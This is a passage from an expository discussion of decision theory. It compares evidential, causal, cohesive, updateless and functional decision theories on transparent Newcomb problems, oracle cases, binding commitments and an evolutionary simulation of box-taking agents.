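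An oracle's report may also be good evidence about what the agent will do. Suppose smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, nothing else is likely to blacken them, and the oracle says the agent's lungs will blacken. The philosopher Reuben Stern thinks the agent may as well smoke. Gallow disagrees, because an agent who doesn't smoke will have strong evidence that the oracle was wrong. Under EDT, the agent can still have reason not to smoke if it thinks the oracle might be mistaken, because the news that it doesn't smoke is then also news that its lungs will probably be fine.

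EDT does much worse in another of his examples. A pauper has to go into battle and can spend their life savings on armour that raises their chance of surviving from 10% to 90%. They value survival at 100 and their savings at 10. An oracle tells them that they will survive. Given this, the news that they buy the armour is worth 100 and the news that they don't is worth 110, so EDT recommends not buying it. If the oracle had said that they would die, the values would have been 0 and 10, and EDT would have given the same advice. Of the paupers who follow this advice, 90% die. They average 20, while paupers who always buy the armour average 90.

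The oracle's report screens off the armour from survival, just as seeing a full box screens off two-boxing from the million. But the armour helps to keep the pauper alive, whereas taking the second box does not affect what is in the first. As Gallow says of such cases, the pauper knows that they will survive, but not that they will survive whatever they do. If they buy the armour, the armour is probably why the oracle saw them alive.

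CDT doesn't handle this case perfectly either. On Gallow's account of what would happen otherwise, it recommends buying the armour only if the pauper already thinks they are more than 20% likely to buy it. Gallow thinks they should buy it regardless of that probability. He can say this because he asks what the armour would do, and doesn't treat survival as settled when he considers going without it. An agent who follows EDT does treat it as settled, because they update on the oracle's report before comparing the acts. EDT would recommend the armour only if the pauper judged what to do from their position before the oracle spoke.

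## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

A pauper who judged the armour as they would have before the oracle spoke would buy it. Likewise, an agent that judges the transparent boxes as it would have before looking takes only the full box and leaves the $1,000.

### Scoring policies by earlier beliefs

The smallest change to EDT keeps Jeffrey's formula but applies it to policies, using the beliefs the agent held before it looked. If *e* stands for each thing the agent might see, then:

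V(policy) = the sum, over every *e*, of P(*e* | policy) × V(*e* and the act the policy prescribes for *e*)

The table gives the results for a predictor who is 99% accurate about what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

| Policy | Chance of seeing a full box | News value |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | 99% | $990,000 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | 1% | $11,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 99% | $990,010 |
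| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 1% | $10,010 |

The best policy is to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty. The predictor ignores what the agent does when the box is empty, so taking the $1,000 then adds $10 to the average payoff. Taking it when the box is full would add $1,000 each time, but the agent would then see a full box in 1% of games instead of 99%. The best policy beats always two-boxing as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

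An agent that uses this rule has no reason to avoid looking. It can expect $10 more from a transparent box than from a closed one, whereas an agent that follows standard EDT would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed.

Unlike standard EDT, the rule scores policies instead of single acts and uses the agent's earlier beliefs instead of its current ones. Both changes are necessary. An agent that used its earlier beliefs but scored single acts would one-box even in front of an empty box. An agent that scored policies using its current beliefs would take both boxes once it was certain that the box was full, because no policy could then make that more or less likely.

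### Two sequential versions of EDT

Everitt and colleagues extend EDT to agents that make several choices in a row, and they find two natural ways to do it. Both versions value an act by what the agent expects to observe next and what it expects to gain afterwards. They differ in the evidence they use to predict the next observation:

Action-evidential version: P(next observation | history, next act)

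Policy-evidential version: P(next observation | history, next act, rest of the policy)

The second version therefore counts what the agent would do in situations that may never come up. In both versions, the agent updates its beliefs after every observation and can adopt only time-consistent policies, meaning those it will still want to follow when each later choice arrives.

Their example Newcomb with Looking lets the agent look into the closed box for free before it chooses. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, the six possible policies have these values:

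| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Look, one-box only if the box is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if the box is full | $500,500 | $500,500 |

Under both versions the agent declines to look and then one-boxes. For the action-evidential agent, looking by itself is no evidence about the contents. It expects to find the box full half the time and to take both boxes either way, so it values looking at $501,000. The policy-evidential agent also counts its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the box is empty, which lowers the value of looking to $11,000.

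Looking and then one-boxing gets the same policy-evidential score as not looking. But that policy isn't time-consistent, so the agent can't adopt it. Once the agent has seen the million, both versions recommend taking the extra $1,000. An agent that updates on what it sees will therefore take the $1,000 even if it conditions on a whole policy.

The last row shows $500,500, not $990,010, because Everitt and colleagues model the predictor differently. In their model, one-boxing is 99% likely if the box is full and two-boxing is 99% likely if it is empty, whether or not the agent has looked. An agent that one-boxes only when the box is full takes the likely action in both cases, so its policy is no evidence about the contents.

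Treating the whole policy as evidence can also make EDT's advice worse. In another of their examples, a parasite makes people want to pet kittens. Petting a kitten is worth 1, an untreated infection is worth −10, and a doctor will remove the parasite for 4. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays for treatment. The policy-evidential agent notes that it would refuse to pet a kitten if it met one, and takes this as evidence that it is healthy. It therefore values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't get treated. Critics see the same mistake in the smoking lesion, but here the agent's evidence is a choice it hasn't yet faced. Evaluating policies changes EDT's advice about transparent boxes, but EDT still has trouble with acts that are only symptoms.

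### Binding oneself in advance

Ordinary EDT is enough for an agent that can bind itself before it sees the evidence, because signing a binding promise to follow the best policy is an act that EDT can evaluate. If the predictor takes the promise into account, the news that the agent signs is worth $990,010 and the news that it stays free to choose is worth $11,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,010 to make the promise.

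A penalty is enough to bind the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a contract under which the agent loses $2,000 if it two-boxes. Under that contract, when one box holds $1,000,000, taking both yields $999,000 and taking only the full box yields $1,000,000, so ordinary EDT recommends leaving the $1,000. The agent leaves it because the contract changes the payoffs. An agent that scores policies leaves the $1,000 even when it is free to take both boxes and faces no penalty for doing so.

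Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that agents who can't bind themselves sometimes end up worse off even though their decision theory isn't at fault. In their best-known case, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her better off. So she accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would get most of the apple and stay in Eden.

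Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls their defence the Binding Principle: a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He shows that the principle would greatly help evidentialists. An agent that follows EDT and can bind itself gets rich from transparent boxes, so its poverty without binding would no longer count against EDT. The principle would help causalists less. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, an agent that follows CDT sees no point in binding itself to one-box, and it ends up poor even though it could have bound itself.

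But Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent extra options creates a different decision problem, and good results there don't excuse bad results in the original one. He points out that omniscience would also improve an agent's results, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory's bad advice to agents who aren't omniscient. He accepts only a weaker claim, that a theory isn't at fault for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. That claim doesn't protect EDT, because an agent can follow the rule of doing whatever it would have bound itself to do.

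### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule of this kind is cohesive decision theory. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might ever face. A decision problem here consists of the agent's beliefs, utilities and options at the time. In the evidential version of the theory, a strategy's score is:

The sum, over every possible world *w*, of P₀(*w* | the agent follows the strategy) × U₀(*w*)

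P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, which the theory holds fixed for the agent's whole life. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act that strategy prescribes for the present situation. Given a strategy of one-boxing on seeing a full box, the agent's initial probability of a full box is 99%. So when the agent sees a full box, it leaves the $1,000.

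The agent still uses what it has learned. Its current beliefs are part of the decision problem, so the best strategy prescribes one act for an agent that sees a million dollars and another for an agent that sees an empty box. The evidence determines which instruction the agent follows, but doesn't change the strategies' scores.

The theory also has a causal version, which scores a strategy by what following it would cause. This version presumably recommends taking both boxes if the predictor made her forecast before the agent existed, since nothing in the agent's life could have affected the forecast.

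Meacham thinks a good decision rule should normally recommend itself. Before it looks, an agent using EDT's formula values the news that it will follow EDT at $11,000, and the news that it will follow a rule of one-boxing whatever it sees at $990,000. EDT therefore fails Meacham's test even for an agent that expects to update correctly, keep the same utilities and stick to its rule.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

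Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. It treats the agent as a program and picks the best output for each input the program might receive. The program evaluates outputs using its initial probabilities, which it never updates. For the input "the box is full", the best output is to one-box, because the predictor has filled the box in most of the worlds where the program gives that output.

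In that respect the theory is close to the cohesive one. Unlike the cohesive theory, it counts the effects of a program's output everywhere that program runs, which may include a predictor's model of the agent. Stating exactly what a program's output affects has been difficult. Everitt and colleagues consider updateless decision theory a more promising way to treat an agent as part of its world, but they note that it had not yet been explicitly formalized.

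Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai and Meacham among those whose ideas resemble their functional decision theory. In their theory, the agent evaluates the possible outputs of its decision function, the rule that turns its beliefs and goals into an act. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7,336 on one screen can be fairly sure the other shows the same number. If the sum had a different answer, both screens would show it. In the same way, the agent supposes that if its function gave a different output, an accurate prediction of that output would have been different too.

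The agent holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on the function's output, so it smokes in the lesion case, unlike an agent that scores policies by EDT's formula. The lesion causes cancer through a process that doesn't involve predicting the agent's choice, so the agent gives cancer the same probability whether it smokes or abstains. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. It would readily commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't protect it from cancer.

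An agent that sees a full box asks what would follow if its function's output for "I see a full box" were to two-box. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent expects $11,000 from that output and $990,010 from one-boxing. EDT's formula gives the same figures for the two policies. But the agent reaches the $11,000 figure by imagining that the full box in front of it would probably have been empty.

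Many people find that absurd. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* replies that under CDT the agent must imagine something just as strange, namely that its choice changes while an accurate forecast of that choice stays the same. A more practical difficulty is that nobody has a method for determining from data which things depend on an agent's decision function. The paper calls this the biggest open problem for functional decision theory. Thought experiments with an idealized predictor stipulate the answer, but a real predictor might use anything from a detailed model of the agent to a hunch based on its clothes, so the theory's advice depends on a judgement that it doesn't explain how to make.

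### A population of box-takers

The same paper also tries to settle the question of the transparent boxes by simulating 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half functional decision theory. In each generation, every agent faced a 99% accurate predictor 100 times, with $1,000 in one box and either $10,000 or nothing in the other. The program then copied 1% of the agents, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also reassigned 0.1% to a random type.

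The agents that followed functional decision theory soon took over, even when every agent started out following CDT, since the random reassignments introduced a few agents that followed other theories. They spread quickly because one-boxing on seeing a full box averages 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $9,910 a game, while always two-boxing averages $1,100.

In six further runs, the simulation drew both prizes at random, with the predictor's accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%. Functional decision theory quickly dominated in three of them, where the least accurate predictor was right 68.9% of the time. The other three runs need not count against the theory, because its followers leave the smaller prize only if the predictor is accurate enough, given the sizes of the two prizes. When she is right 60% of the time, for example, they leave it only if it is less than a third of the larger one.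 Otherwise they take both boxes, as followers of CDT do, and the two types earn the same on average.

The author left EDT out of the simulation because of EDT's problems and unpopularity. Followers of EDT would have two-boxed when they saw a full box and earned the same $1,100 as followers of CDT.

Both sides of the debate would have expected this result, since even two-boxers agree that people who leave the $1,000 end up richer. The simulation can't show that leaving it is rational, because it makes wealth the measure of success by letting the richest agents reproduce. The result also depends on the choice of what the predictor rewards, and a program that filled boxes only for followers of CDT would have produced the opposite result.

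Yudkowsky and Soares answer that last point. Their example of an unfair test is a predictor who rewards agents for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent that decides any other way is punished whatever it does. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. This is a reasonable test of fairness, and the simulated game passes it. But a two-boxer can agree and still ask why an agent with $10,000 already in front of it should leave the other $1,000.

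### If the agent might be the prediction

Ordinary EDT can also recommend leaving the $1,000 if the agent isn't sure that the full box is real. Suppose the predictor makes her forecasts by running a perfect simulation of the agent, showing it a full box and watching what it does. If the simulation has the same experiences as the agent, then an agent that sees a full box can't tell which of the two it is. (An agent that sees an empty box knows that it is real, because the predictor simulates only the other case, so it takes the $1,000.)

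Suppose also that the agent cares how much money the real agent gets, whichever of the two it happens to be. If it one-boxes, the real agent gets $1,000,000. If it two-boxes, let *s* be the probability that it is the simulation. The real agent then gets $1,000 with probability *s* and $1,001,000 otherwise, so the news value of two-boxing is:

*s* × $1,000 + (1 − *s*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − *s* × $1,000,000

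EDT recommends one-boxing if *s* is above one in a thousand. With a perfect simulation, *s* is 1, because a real agent that would take both boxes never sees a full box. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000. Its value was undefined when the predictor and the agent's eyes were both infallible, but it is defined here because a simulated agent can see a full box and take both.

Even a faint suspicion of being simulated can be enough. Imagine a million games played by agents that would take both boxes on seeing a full one. If the predictor is 99% accurate, about 10,000 of these agents see a full box because of her mistakes. If she used a simulation in just ten of the games, there would also be ten simulated agents looking at full boxes, and *s* would already be about one in a thousand. So if the agent thinks there is more than about a one-in-100,000 chance that she works this way, it should leave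 the $1,000. (This counts a simulated agent as one more agent that the observer might be, which is a disputed way of reasoning about one's own place in the world.)

The conclusion depends on what the agent cares about. If it cares only about real money that it will receive itself, EDT still recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason. With a perfect simulation, an agent that one-boxes is as likely to be real as simulated, so the news that it one-boxes is worth $500,000. An agent that two-boxes must be simulated, so the news that it two-boxes is worth nothing. But if the agent values simulated dollars as much as real ones and doesn't care what happens to the other agent, EDT recommends two-boxing, because it pays $1,000 more whether the agent is real or simulated.

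CDT can recommend one-boxing here too. If a simulated agent leaves the $1,000, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. So an agent that thinks it may well be simulated, and that cares about the real agent's money, has a causal reason to one-box. An agent that cares only about its own money has no such reason.

This defence depends on the agent doubting whether it is real. A predictor might rely on a brain scan, a questionnaire or a simulation too crude to have any experiences, and an agent that was certain of this would know that it was real. If critics add this certainty to the story, ordinary EDT would again recommend taking both boxes, whereas the policy-based rules would still recommend leaving the $1,000.

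### What the agent gives up

The obvious drawback of these rules is that the agent turns down money it could have for certain, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The amount can be large. If the open box holds $900,000, one-boxing on seeing a full box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $900,000 = $999,000, and always two-boxing is worth $910,000. An agent that scores policies would therefore take $1,000,000 even when it can see that $1,900,000 is available.

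Defenders reply that such agents face this choice far more often than agents who would take everything. They see the same reasoning in the hitchhiker who pays the driver and the homeowner who ignores the XOR blackmailer's letter. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their agent gets the benefit of a binding commitment without having to find or pay for one. According to the evolutionary paper, opponents ask why anyone should act to reduce the chance of a bad situation they are already in. The question is even harder to avoid at the full box, because the agent is already in the good situation and is reducing its winnings.

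An agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box at least gets the million, but an agent that scores policies sometimes gets nothing for its sacrifice. In Weatherson's coin game, such an agent always announces "Up", because that policy has by far the highest average payoff before the coin lands. It announces "Up" even after seeing the coin land tails, when "Down" would get it 10 more. The policy would have done very well on heads, but the agent already knows that the coin didn't land heads.

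The decision rules also have to specify which earlier beliefs count. "The beliefs held before looking" is clear when the agent learns how the game works and then sees what is in the box. But an agent might see the million first and hear about the predictor afterwards, so that it never had beliefs about the game while still uncertain about the contents. It seems odd that the order in which the agent learns these two facts should make a $1,000 difference to its payoff.

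Meacham considers several answers. Using the first beliefs the agent ever had seems arbitrary. It would also have the awkward result that, on his evidential theory, an agent born knowing what was in the box would take both boxes. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. These don't depend on the order in which it learned things. Another possibility is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal agent in the same situation. Either choice raises an old question in the philosophy of probability, whether there is a single correct set of beliefs for someone who knows nothing. If there isn't, two agents with the same evidence and aims could have good reason to treat the same full box differently.

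Meacham argues that it is hard to object to the role of old beliefs without begging the question. If acting "reasonably" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the critic has assumed that standard decision theory is right. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already acting reasonably. He thinks the theory is justified to the extent that its advice seems right case by case. That test is fair, but it doesn't clearly favour his theory here, because he lists one-boxing in front of transparent boxes among its counterintuitive consequences.

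His other example of such a consequence involves an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go. According to ordinary EDT she should stay at home, because she would probably drink at the bar.
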